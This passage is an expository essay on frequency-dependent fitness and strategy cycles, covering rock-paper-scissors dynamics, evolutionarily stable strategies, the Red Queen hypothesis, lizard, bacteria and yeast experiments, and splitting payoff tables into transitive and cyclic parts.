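# Competition against moving targets: frequency-dependent fitness, strategy cycles and the value of self-optimization

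## Fitness that depends on what rivals do

In much of nature and commerce, and in any game with an opponent, a design's success depends on the designs it competes against. A plant evolves a poison and the insects that eat it evolve resistance. A firm finds a cheaper process and its competitors copy it. Biologists, game theorists and economists study such contests with largely the same tools, and they all ask whether aggressive improvement is worthwhile when rivals respond to every improvement. This question matters most for an agent capable of self-optimization, meaning deliberate change to its own design to compete better, because such an agent can choose how much and how often to change.

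Engineers design a bridge for a certain load that does not adapt to the design, so a margin of strength that helps today will still help in twenty years. A chess player with a new opening has a moving target, because opponents adapt. The opening wins games while they are unprepared for it, but every win also shows it to them. They look for a reply at home, and a year later the opening may lead to worse positions than the dull line the player gave up for it, even though the moves themselves have not changed.

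Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tested both fixed and moving targets by having a large language model write programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. With a fixed target, the resulting programs could between them beat or draw with 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any single one beat only about 28%. They were specialists, tuned to beat particular rivals but weak against others. When each new program had to face all the previous winners, so that the target shifted every round, the programs moved towards being generalists, which do acceptably against a wide range of rivals, including ones they have not met.

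### Rare and common

In biology, fitness is roughly the number of offspring an individual can expect to leave. Outside biology, it is whatever measure of success decides which designs spread, such as profit or games won. Fitness is frequency-dependent when a strategy's success depends on how common each of the competing strategies is. The rival mix is the current share of each strategy among one's competitors.

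Under negative frequency dependence, a strategy does better when it is rare. A back road around a traffic jam, for example, saves time only while few drivers take it. The textbook example in biology is the sex ratio. Every child has one mother and one father, so in a population with four females to each male, the average male has four times as many children as the average female. Parents of sons then have more grandchildren, and sons become more common until the sexes are equal in number and the advantage disappears.

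Under positive frequency dependence, by contrast, a strategy does better when it is common. Driving on the left is a good idea where others do it. Birds learn to avoid a poisonous butterfly's wing pattern after a few unpleasant meals, and a butterfly is less likely to be one of those meals if many others share its pattern. Common strategies therefore tend to stay common, and a better design may fail merely because it is new. The worry about self-defeating improvement comes mostly from negative frequency dependence, where a strategy's advantage shrinks as it spreads.

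### Rock-paper-scissors

A payoff matrix is a table of what each strategy earns against each other strategy. For rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss costing 1, it looks like this, with the payoff going to the player named on the left:

| | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Competition is transitive when, if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Contests of pure strength are transitive, so "stronger" has a clear meaning in them. Rock-paper-scissors is a nontransitive cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Such cycles can also have more than three options. No option in a cycle is the strongest, so it only makes sense to ask which strategy earns most against a given opponent or mix of rivals. That strategy is called the best response. Paper is the best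 response to rock, but once a player switches from rock to paper, the best response to that player becomes scissors.

A player can get out of this chase with a mixed strategy, which chooses among options with set probabilities. Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. The rows then give average payoffs of *s* − *p* for rock, *r* − *s* for paper and *p* − *r* for scissors. These payoffs add up to zero, so either all three are zero or at least one reply wins on average. All three are zero only when *r* = *p* = *s* = 1/3.

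This makes playing each move one third of the time the only strategy that nobody can beat on average. It earns an average of zero against every opponent. If both players use it, neither gains by changing alone, and a set of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses, relative to the value of the game, against the opponent best suited to beat it. The value of the game is what a player gets on average when both sides play the equilibrium, which is zero here. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. Playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 1/4, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time. The equal mix has an exploitability of zero.

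The equal mix is safe, but it gives up possible gains. Against someone who always plays rock, paper wins a point every round, while the equal mix averages zero. Whether to switch to paper depends on how long the opponent will keep playing rock.

### Strategies that a population can settle on

Selection can bring a population to an equilibrium without any animal calculating it. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals of the same species so seldom fight to the death. In many snake species, for example, the males wrestle without using their fangs. Such restraint was usually explained as good for the species, but Maynard Smith and Price asked whether it could benefit the individual. They simulated 2,000 fights for each pairing of five strategies. Mouse never attacks dangerously and flees from anyone who does. Hawk always attacks. Bully attacks, but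 backs down when the opponent fights back. Retaliator fights by convention until attacked, then attacks in return. Prober-Retaliator does the same, but occasionally attacks first and presses on if it meets no resistance. A win earned 60 points and a serious injury lost 100, with smaller amounts for scratches and time saved.

| Opponent | Mouse earns | Hawk earns | Bully earns | Retaliator earns | Prober-Retaliator earns |
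|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

Each row gives each type's average payoff per fight against one type of opponent, which is also what it would get per fight in a population made up almost wholly of that opponent. Among Mice, no type does better than a Hawk. Among Hawks, a Hawk loses 19.5 points a fight while a Mouse gains 19.5 by running away, so aggression stops being an advantage once it is common.

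Maynard Smith and Price drew from this the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Their rough definition is a strategy such that, if most of a population adopts it, no mutant strategy would have higher fitness. More exactly, strategy I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, either I earns more against I than J does, or they earn the same against I and I earns more against J than J earns against itself. The second condition is needed because a mutant that ties against I can increase by chance until mutants regularly meet each other.

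Maynard Smith and Price counted Retaliator as an ESS because no strategy earns more against Retaliators than Retaliator itself does. It falls a little short of the exact definition, since Mice and Retaliators both earn 29.0 against either type, which lets Mice drift in. Prober-Retaliators earn 27.7 points more than Retaliators do against each Mouse and 2.1 points less against each Retaliator, so probing starts to pay once Mice exceed 2.1/29.8 of the population, which is the 7% threshold that Maynard Smith and Price report. Their main conclusion survives, since Hawk loses out either way, but it depends on the numbers. When the chance of injury from one dangerous move rises from 10% to 90%, striking first pays and Hawk becomes an ESS. An ESS is also stable only against the strategies considered, so a sixth strategy could upset the population.

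Sometimes no single behavior can be stable. Maynard Smith and Price also analyzed contests without weapons, in which both sides lose fitness for as long as the contest lasts and whoever holds out longer wins a prize worth *v*. Any fixed waiting time loses to a slightly longer one, until waiting takes away more fitness than the prize is worth and giving up at once does better. Their solution is to choose a waiting time at random, with probability density (1/*v*)e^(−*x*/*v*), where *x* is the fitness lost by waiting. Against this strategy, every waiting time has an average payoff of zero, just as every option does against the equal mix in rock-paper-scissors. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) concluded that an ESS is likely to be mixed whenever the contest is symmetric, meaning that the two sides differ only in their strategies.

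Rock-paper-scissors shows that a Nash equilibrium need not be an ESS. The equal mix of the three moves is a Nash equilibrium because no strategy does better against it than it does against itself. Rock does equally well against it, so to be an ESS the equal mix would have to earn more against rock than rock earns against itself. Both earn zero, so the equal mix is not an ESS, and if a population moves away from it, selection does not bring it back.

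### How the shares move

To see where such a population goes instead, one needs a rule for how the rival mix changes. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker supplied the standard one in 1978, the replicator equation. In words, a strategy's share grows, in proportion to its current size, at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. In symbols:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ)

Here xᵢ is the share of strategy *i*, fᵢ is its average payoff against the current mix, and φ is the population's average payoff. A strategy spreads when it earns more than the population average, even if it earns very little, and shrinks when it earns less, even if it earns more than it did last year.

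In rock-paper-scissors every win is someone else's loss, so the average payoff φ is always zero and the equation for rock becomes d*r*/dt = *r*(*s* − *p*). Rock spreads while scissors outnumber paper. Its spread helps paper, which then helps scissors, and the shares cycle around the equal mix forever. The average payoff stays at zero however fast the population changes.

Small changes to the payoffs alter this picture a good deal. Kleshnina, Streipert and colleagues (2021), in *Mistakes can stabilise the dynamics of rock-paper-scissors games*, use a version where a loss subtracts 2 and a win adds only 1. The equal mix is then unstable, and the shares swing wider and wider, bringing each strategy in turn close to extinction. If a win adds 2 and a loss subtracts 1, the swings shrink and the equal mix becomes a true ESS. In the same paper, when individuals sometimes played a strategy other than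 the one they had chosen, the cycle could break and a single strategy could take over. So A beating B, B beating C and C beating A does not guarantee lasting cycles.

### The Red Queen

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that in her country one must run as fast as one can just to stay put. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen used this image in 1973 to explain a puzzle in the fossil record. *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth, 2017) recounts that he had set out to show that a group's risk of extinction rises with its age, but found that the risk neither rises nor falls, so a genus that has lasted fifty million years faces the same risk as a new one.

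Van Valen's evidence came from survivorship curves, which plot how many members of a group remain after a given time. If the risk of extinction is a constant δ, the number left after time *t* is N₀e^(−δ*t*), where N₀ is the starting number, and the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With a risk of 0.1 per million years, half of any set of genera disappears about every seven million years, whatever their age. He drew on about 25,000 groups, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. Van Valen (1979), in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, restated that the risk was constant, within observed error, for almost all groups whose members share a similar ecology, but that it differed from group to group. The paleontologist David Raup had by then named the result Van Valen's Law.

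Van Valen's explanation was competition. Each species improves, but so do the species it competes with, eats or runs from, and every improvement in one makes life worse for others, so adaptation never produces a lasting margin of safety. His later paper, *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy*, gave the idea a physical basis by arguing that the energy available to living things is roughly constant, so one species can expand only at the expense of others. He added that selection favors the strategy with the best average return over short periods, and the strategy whose worst outcome is least bad over long ones. If he was right, the advantage shifts from specialists towards robust species as the period lengthens.

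The evidence for the law is mixed. *The Red Queen Revisited* (2008) found that in most intervals of the marine fossil record, older genera had a lower risk of extinction than young ones. *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays* (Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency among species across 145 million years of fossils, with those under four million years old the most vulnerable. In the earlier studies it lists, extinction risk rises with age in trilobites and North American mammals but falls with age in ammonoids and mammalian carnivores.

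Žliobaitė and colleagues compared fossil mammals with a random model and found that the time when a genus stops expanding correlates with the intensity of competition (0.48 in North America and 0.86 in Europe, against about 0.2 in the model), while its final disappearance is more closely related to environmental change. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the data cover only 18 and 13 time steps and the study measures competition only by the number of genera found per site. But it fits a more modest version of the Red Queen hypothesis, in which rivals end a group's growth and something else often causes its extinction.

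Another weakness of the explanation, apart from the fossils, is that a rival's improvement does not always force a response. The stock of resources need not be constant, and many organisms get by perfectly well in conditions that do not quite suit them.

Geneticists took up the name for something narrower, which the science blogger rpg (2010) calls "a bit different" in *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis*. Parasites adapt to the most common type of host because it gives them the most opportunities. Rare host types escape, multiply, become common, and then attract parasites in turn. This is another case of negative frequency dependence, and it offers a reason for sexual reproduction, which shuffles genes and keeps producing rare types. Van Valen was concerned with the survival of whole groups over millions of years, while the geneticists' version concerns the shares of types within a population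 over generations. Both involve Red Queen dynamics, in which competitors continually adapt but none makes a lasting relative gain.

### Arms races and cycles

Red Queen dynamics can be an arms race or a cycle. In an arms race, coevolution runs in one direction and later forms beat all earlier ones. For example, predators and prey both get faster, and today's predator would easily catch the prey of long ago. In a cycle, today's winner may lose to a form that has vanished, as paper, after replacing rock, would lose to the scissors that rock had replaced. In both cases each side may keep winning about half the time against current rivals, so telling them apart requires testing current forms against old opponents.

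How hard a competitor should try to improve depends heavily on whether it is in an arms race or a cycle. In an arms race, competitors must keep improving just to hold their relative position, and their improvements remain useful against all older designs. In a cycle, a design made to beat the current mix may be no better overall than the one it replaced, an abandoned design may become effective again, and a player who keeps to the equal mix can stop improving without falling behind.

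Kumar and colleagues set up their Core War rounds with this in mind. Each new program had to face all the earlier champions together, so one that beat the latest champion but lost to the first would score badly. The method is a form of self-play, in which an AI system trains against current or past copies of itself. Developers of game-playing systems have extended self-play into leagues, which are training populations where some agents are there only to find weaknesses in others.

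## Why a winning change loses its advantage

The move that beats the current favorite scores less as more players adopt it. Suppose that 60% of a large population plays rock, 20% plays paper and 20% plays scissors, and that, as before, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, so it averages 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per game and spreads. Once 60% play paper and 20% play each of the other moves, paper's wins and losses cancel and it averages 0. Scissors now averages 0.4, so it spreads. When 60% play scissors and 20% play each of the other two, paper averages −0.4.

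| Shares of rock, paper and scissors | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earn | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Under the replicator equation, a single population passes through all three rows in this order. Paper's payoff first rises to about 0.42, because scissors are still dying out as paper begins to spread, and then it falls. A strategy's share stops growing when its payoff falls to the population average, so each strategy is most common just as its advantage runs out. Copying the most common strategy is therefore a poor policy here, because paper's payoff is zero when its share peaks and negative from then on.

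Paper's gains and losses also cancel exactly over a full cycle. Because the average payoff is zero, paper's share grows at a proportional rate equal to paper's payoff, so the change in the logarithm of its share over any period equals a paper player's total payoff in that period. After one cycle the share is back where it started, so the total is zero. Someone who plays paper for the whole cycle therefore has no net gain, and only someone who drops it early enough keeps any of what they won.

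Mean fitness, in the last column of the table, is zero whatever the strategies' shares, because every win is another competitor's loss. It therefore never rises, even though selection constantly replaces losers with winners.

### Fisher's theorem and the deteriorating environment

Constant mean fitness seems to contradict the best-known theorem about natural selection. The geneticist R. A. Fisher stated that a species' fitness rises at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness, which measures how much its members differ in the fitness they inherit. Most biologists took him to mean that selection always raises the average. Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, explain that he meant something narrower, building on Price (1972), who had divided any change in mean fitness into a part due to natural selection and a part due to a changing environment.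 With W for average fitness, the two parts are:

selection = W(new population, old environment) − W(old population, old environment)

environment = W(new population, new environment) − W(new population, old environment)

Fisher's theorem concerns only the part of the change in mean fitness that selection causes, which equals the genetic variance in fitness. He usually called the other part the deterioration of the environment, and by "environment" he meant the weather, the food supply and also every other member of the population. A strategy that spreads therefore changes the environment of everyone who has to face it.

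In the rock-paper-scissors example, where players simply copy themselves, the genetic variance is the variance in payoffs, which at 60% rock is 0.6 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.064. If the population kept facing the old rival mix while its own members changed, its average payoff would rise at a rate of 0.064 per unit of time. But its members are the rival mix, so the mix changes with them, and the environment part is −0.064, which cancels this gain. Rock players' payoff drops at a rate of 0.16 as papers replace scissors, even though they have done nothing differently, while the payoffs of paper and scissors each rise at a rate of 0.08.

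Fisher expected such cancelling in nature because a species whose growth rate stayed above zero would soon overrun the world, and one whose growth rate stayed below zero would die out. The average growth rate therefore has to stay near zero, however strong selection is.

Frank and Slatkin apply this to the puzzle of why average clutch size does not grow in many bird species, even though birds that lay more eggs seem to have higher fitness and some of the variation in clutch size is genetic. They use a model by Fred Cooke and colleagues in which a pair's clutch depends on the size of its territory and on how many eggs it can raise per unit of land. Territory size depends on how aggressive a bird is compared with the average. If selection makes all the birds more aggressive, there is still the same amount of land to share, so neither the average clutch nor the population grows. If selection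 instead makes birds better at raising eggs on a given patch, the population grows until territories have shrunk in proportion, and the average clutch again stays the same.

Price found the theorem disappointing because its standard of fitness keeps shifting, and he would have preferred a theorem that measured progress against a fixed standard. Later work has mostly filled in what the theorem leaves out. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, developed a version of Fisher's fuller model, with terms for the deteriorating environment and for crowding. Fisher et al. (2019), a different Fisher, showed how traits can keep evolving without any adaptation when the social environment evolves along with them.

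### When the cycle shrinks and when it grows

The cycle keeps its size only if a win is worth exactly as much as a loss costs. Let a win earn *a* and a loss cost *b*, so that rock's payoff is *a* × *s* − *b* × *p*, and likewise for the others. The product *r* × *p* × *s* is a convenient measure of how even the population is. It is largest at the equal mix, where it is 1/27, and zero as soon as one strategy dies out. Applying the replicator equation to each share gives the product's proportional rate of growth:

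(*a* − *b*) × ½[(*r* − *p*)² + (*p* − *s*)² + (*s* − *r*)²]

The squares can't be negative, so whether the product grows or shrinks depends on the sign of *a* − *b*. If *a* is greater than *b*, the product grows until the three shares are equal, and the population spirals inward. If *a* equals *b*, the product never changes and the population repeats the same loop forever, which is why the three rows of the table, each with a product of 0.024, belong to one cycle. If *b* is greater than *a*, the product shrinks towards zero and the population spirals outward, with longer and longer waits between takeovers. In a real population, some strategy eventually dies out, which ends the cycle.

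Mean fitness is no longer constant when *a* and *b* differ, because the winner's gain no longer equals the loser's loss. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the average payoff is 0.28 at 60% rock and rises to 0.33 at the equal mix. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, it is −0.33 at the equal mix and climbs towards zero as the population spirals outward, but only because nearly everyone then plays the same move and few meetings produce a loser. In both cases the average can improve a little, up to a limit that depends on the payoffs.

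### Mutation and mistakes

These results assume that rock players have only rock-playing offspring. Mobilia relaxed this in *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (2009) and found a fourth outcome, a loop of fixed size that the population settles into whether it starts inside or outside the loop. In *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (2015), Toupo and Strogatz studied a version in which a win earns 1, a loss costs 1 + ε, and each type turns into each of the other two at a rate μ. Close to the equal mix, the payoffs push the population outward at a rate of ε/6 and mutation pulls it back at a rate of 3μ, so the two balance when μ = ε/18. The population settles at the equal mix if μ is higher than this and keeps circling at a steady distance if μ is lower. The loop widens as mutation becomes rarer, and when mutation is very rare each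 strategy in turn still comes close to extinction.

If a loss lowers fitness by 10% more than a win raises it (ε = 0.1), a mutation rate of about 0.6% is enough to stop the cycling when all three strategies can mutate into one another. If rock can only mutate into paper and no other mutation is possible, the threshold is about ε/3, six times as high. If paper mutates into rock, against the direction in which selection is moving the population, a high enough rate can eliminate scissors and leave rock and paper coexisting. Toupo and Strogatz suspect that stable cycles exist for every pattern of mutation but have proved it only for some.

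Mistakes in playing a strategy are different from mutation, since a rock player who plays paper by accident still has rock-playing offspring. Whether such mistakes end the cycle, as in the earlier result, depends on how many there are. In one example by Kleshnina and colleagues, players are more likely to play some moves by mistake than others. Scissors can take over once errors have a weight of 60% in the model, and above about 92% only rock can take over, but these are very high error rates. At the maximum error rate, the surviving "rock" players play paper two thirds of the time.

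### Lizards

Biologists have to estimate the payoff table for wild animals. The best-known attempt is Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively's 1996 study of side-blotched lizards, reprinted in Hilbe's *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (2025). Males of this small Californian lizard have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are very aggressive and hold large territories. Blue males are less aggressive and hold smaller ones. Yellow males look like females, defend no territory, and sneak into other males' territories to mate.

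Sinervo and Lively followed the lizards on a 250-meter sandstone outcrop from 1990 to 1995. They marked every adult and used daily counts to map where each one lived. From 1991 on, they tracked between 62 and 127 males a year. They estimated a male's fitness by counting the females living only on his range, plus a share of the females whose ranges overlapped those of several males. Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995.

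Their estimates of how many females a male gained per neighbor of another color fit a cycle. In 1993 an orange male gained 1.10 exclusive females for each blue neighbor. In 1992 a yellow male gained 0.23 exclusive females and 0.54 shared ones for each orange neighbor. Blue males gained 0.25 shared females for each yellow neighbor. So orange beats blue, yellow beats orange and blue beats yellow. Each color could invade when rare and declined when common.

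The evidence is good but more limited than its fame suggests. Six years of data from one outcrop cover only one cycle. Some of the estimates rest on few encounters. For example, orange males in 1993 had an average of only 0.09 blue neighbors. In 1992 and 1993, no color had a clear overall advantage, although the proportions of the colors kept changing.

Sinervo and Lively assumed that each color had its own gene variant. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* by sequencing the lizards' DNA. According to The New York Times (2026), they found that orange and blue males differ at one spot in the genome, and that a male needs two copies of the orange variant to turn orange. They found no genetic difference between blue and yellow males. Ammon Corl suspects that a male turns blue only if he wins some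 territory, which seems at odds with the 1996 estimate that throat color is 96% heritable. If Corl is right, only two inherited designs are competing, one that always fights for territory and one that fights or sneaks depending on its circumstances.

A balance between several types can also end when a new type appears. Uller et al. (2026), in *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism*, studied European wall lizards, in which three color types had coexisted for around a million years. A recently evolved white-throated type was so much more successful that it upset the balance.

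### Bacteria that poison their rivals

Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* make colicin, a toxin that kills other *E. coli*. About 3% of the toxin makers burst and release it, and the rest are immune. The toxin kills sensitive cells, but resistant cells survive because they have altered the surface proteins that let it in. Those proteins also take in food, so resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones. They still grow faster than toxin makers, which have to carry the toxin genes. Each type therefore outcompetes one of the others and loses to the third.

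In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale tested whether the three strains could live together. They first grew the strains on plates for 24 hours and found that resistant cells went through 0.73 times as many doublings as sensitive cells and 1.9 times as many as toxin makers. Then they grew all three strains together in three settings, with three copies of each. In shaken flasks, every cell could meet every other. On static plates, the researchers pressed each day's growth onto velvet and then onto a fresh plate, so that every patch of bacteria kept its place. On mixed plates, they pressed the old plate onto the velvet several times at random angles, which scrambled the pattern.

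All three strains stayed abundant on the static plates for the whole week, or about 66 generations. Photographs show patches of resistant cells advancing on toxin makers, and toxin makers on sensitive cells. In the flasks and on the mixed plates, only the resistant strain survived. The toxin reached the sensitive cells everywhere and wiped them out, and then the resistant cells outgrew the toxin makers. With the sensitive cells gone, no strain could beat the resistant one. Mixing allowed one strain to win everywhere at once, while on the static plates each strain soon lost its local gains to another.

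The researchers stopped after a week because new resistant mutants had begun to arise from the sensitive strain, so the experiment doesn't establish how long the three strains would have lasted. In their computer simulation of the static case, all three could survive for at least 10,000 rounds of turnover.

Limited movement does not guarantee coexistence. In *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions* (2014), Weber, Poxleitner and colleagues put a drop with equal amounts of the same three strains on a plate and let the colony spread for 48 hours. Even when the growth rates made a full cycle, the sensitive strain disappeared from the edge of the colony. In their model, all three coexisted only when growth rates were balanced and either the colony started with fewer toxin makers or the toxin had a shorter reach.

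Coexistence can survive mixing. *Presence of a loner strain maintains cooperation and diversity* (Inglis, Biernaskie and colleagues, 2016) describes an example in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that releases a molecule to collect scarce iron. Cooperators make the molecule, and defectors use it without making any. Loners make a less efficient molecule of their own that the others can't use. Defectors beat cooperators, loners beat defectors and cooperators beat loners. In shaken cultures, loners stabilized the coexistence of cooperators and defectors. The cycle existed only while iron was scarce. When iron was plentiful, loners beat both other strains.

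It is less certain that such cycles happen in the wild. The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* reported that Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley saw signs of the *E. coli* cycle in the intestines of mice, but that other researchers were not convinced.

### Students playing for money

People can see the payoffs and think ahead, so they might settle on the equal mix and stay there. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had 360 students play for cash in 60 groups of six, with random pairings in each of 300 rounds. A loss earned 0 points, a tie earned 1, and a win earned 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. The game with a win worth 2 is equivalent to the standard zero-sum game, because subtracting one point from every payoff doesn't change how the moves compare. The equal mix is evolutionarily stable only when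 a win is worth more than 2.

The students played rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, which is close to the equal mix, but the groups' choices cycled. A group that played slightly too much rock tended to move to slightly too much paper, then scissors, then rock again. A full cycle took between 32 and 56 rounds on average, depending on the prize. The cycles appeared at all five prizes, including those for which the replicator equation predicts that cycles die out, and were slightly faster in the second half of the game than in the first.

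Wang and colleagues explain the cycles by how players reacted to the previous round. Winners tended to repeat their move. For prizes of 2 or more, losers were most likely to switch to the move that would have beaten their opponent's. After losing to paper with rock, for example, they tended to play scissors. A model using the measured probabilities of these reactions predicted cycling at 0.017 to 0.035 turns per round, compared with 0.018 to 0.031 in the experiment.

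So the students' overall percentages looked like an unbeatable strategy, but a rival could have used information in the order of their moves. Few could do so in this experiment because opponents changed every round. Reacting to results did not hurt the students either, since their average earnings were slightly above those of the equal mix for every prize value except 2. When a win is worth more than two ties, a group earns more in total by tying less often. Wang and colleagues calculated that a well-chosen reaction rule could earn about 10% more than the equal mix for large prizes, but all the players would have to follow the same rule, and most rules picked at random do slightly worse than the equal mix.

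### Yeast that lost to its ancestor

A direct way to test whether adaptation has made a lineage fitter overall is to let a descendant compete with its ancestor, which is rarely possible in nature. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020) were able to do this in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* because their laboratory had kept frozen samples from an earlier experiment. It had grown about 600 populations of baker's yeast for 1,000 generations, diluting each one about a thousandfold every day. In one population, to their surprise, a clone from generation 1,000 lost to a labeled copy of the original strain.

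They thawed clones from generations 0, 335 and 1,000 of that population and competed them in pairs for 50 generations, varying their starting shares. They chose generations when one type had just taken over the whole population, so that each clone would be typical of its time.

| Later clone | Earlier clone | Advantage of the later clone |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 335 | Generation 0 | 3.8% |
| Generation 1,000 | Generation 335 | 1.2% |
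| Generation 1,000 | Generation 0 | Expected about 5.0%, but it often lost |
| Generation 1,000 | Generation 0, virus removed | 4.3% |

The explanation is a virus that lives inside the yeast cells and passes only from parent to offspring. The virus makes a toxin that kills other yeast, and it makes its host immune to that toxin. The original strain could kill and was immune. By generation 335 the cells could no longer kill but were still immune, and by generation 1,000 they had lost their immunity too. When the generation-1,000 clone competed with the original strain, the original strain's toxin killed it.

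With the virus removed from the original strain, the generation-1,000 clone won by 4.3% whatever the starting shares, so its own genes had improved. With the virus present, the outcome depended on how common each side was, because more killer cells make more toxin. The clone could still win if it started with a large enough share. Because of this positive frequency dependence, the nontransitive cycle appears only when the original strain is common enough to poison its surroundings.

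The yeast lost the toxin because of competition inside each cell among about a hundred copies of the virus. Buskirk and colleagues moved viruses between strains and found that neither making the toxin nor carrying the virus measurably reduced the host's fitness, so saving energy did not explain the loss. To test for competition among the viruses, they mated cells carrying the original virus with cells carrying a mutant and passed the offspring through seven single-cell transfers, which minimized competition between cells. Every line lost the ability to kill, and in most of them the mutant virus took over completely. Once no cell in a population made the toxin, immunity to it was useless, and mutations that destroyed the immunity could accumulate. Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, sum up the result as "two increases made a decrease." They add that it probably doesn't require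 two sets of genes, since rocks that evolved into paper and then into scissors would also lose to their ancestors.

At each step, the yeast competed only with whatever was alive at the time. Immunity helped only against killers, and none were left by the later generations. The descendant therefore benefited from its better genes without being hurt by its weaker defenses in its own population. If Buskirk and colleagues had also made each new type compete with the frozen ancestors, as Kumar and colleagues did with their Core War champions, losing immunity would have been a disadvantage immediately.

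An earlier yeast study reported the same kind of result, but Buskirk and colleagues argue that it probably compared strains living at the same time instead of ancestors and descendants, which would make theirs the first clear case along a single line of descent. They traced only one population in this detail, but of 142 populations with the same founder, about half had lost or weakened their ability to kill by generation 1,000, and about 10% had lost immunity as well. None regained either ability, so the cycle did not complete by itself, and a descendant without immunity was safe as long as no killer arrived from outside.

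## How much of real competition runs in cycles

Most competitors that change get better against some rivals and worse against others, like the yeast that lost to its founder despite its better genes. Whether aggressive self-optimization is self-defeating therefore depends on how much of a contest is skill, where an improvement helps against every rival, and how much is cyclical.

### Splitting a payoff table

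Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, showed how to separate the two. They consider games in which both sides choose from the same strategies and one side's gain is the other's loss. If φ(v, w) is what strategy v earns against strategy w, then φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). They prove that every such game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. In the transitive game, each strategy has a rating f, and the payoff is the difference between ratings:

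φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In the cyclic game, each strategy's wins and losses cancel exactly across all strategies. "Transitive" has a stricter meaning here than in the discussion of rock-paper-scissors, because the margins must also add up. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, A must beat C by 4.

In a small payoff table where every strategy counts equally, a strategy's rating is its average payoff, and the part of the payoffs that differences in rating don't account for is cyclic. Suppose design A beats design B by 7 points, B beats C by 7, and C beats A by 1. If each design ties with itself, A averages (0 + 7 − 1)/3 = 2, B averages 0 and C averages −2.

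| Pairing | Actual margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +7 | +2 | +5 |
| B against C | +7 | +2 | +5 |
| C against A | +1 | −4 | +5 |

The cyclic part is rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 5. If a firm switches from C to B, its rating rises by 2, and it does 7 points better against rivals using B or C. But it does 8 points worse against rivals using A, because it used to win by 1 and now loses by 7. The upgrade is therefore a mistake if most of its rivals use A. In the Nash equilibrium, firms use A and C 7/15 of the time each and B only 1/15. C has the lowest rating but is used as often as A, which has the highest, because only C beats A.

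With a cyclic part of 1 instead of 5, A would beat B and C, and B would beat C, each by 3 points. Moving up would never worsen the result against any opponent. With a cyclic part of 3, the order would still be A, B, C, but moving from C to B would turn a 1-point loss to A into a 5-point loss. An upgrade can therefore worsen the result against some opponent even in a contest with no cycles.

The ratings also depend on which rivals are counted. Balduzzi and colleagues discuss rock-paper-scissors with a second copy of scissors in the table. The game is the same, but rock now averages +1/4 and paper −1/4, so rock looks like the strongest move. If the weights are the actual shares of the strategies in play, a strategy's rating is its average payoff against the current mix of rivals, and it changes when the mix does. A strategy that looks clearly inferior may also belong to a cycle that nobody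 has fully observed. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that rock is inferior.

### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game as their example of a purely cyclic contest. Each strategy is a point on a disc with coordinates (v₁, v₂), and the payoff is:

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

The payoff to v against w is the product of the two points' distances from the center and the sine of the counterclockwise angle from v to w. Each strategy therefore beats those less than half a turn counterclockwise from it and loses to those on the other side. Three points on the rim, a third of a turn apart, form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and on a disc of radius 1 each win has a payoff of about 0.87.

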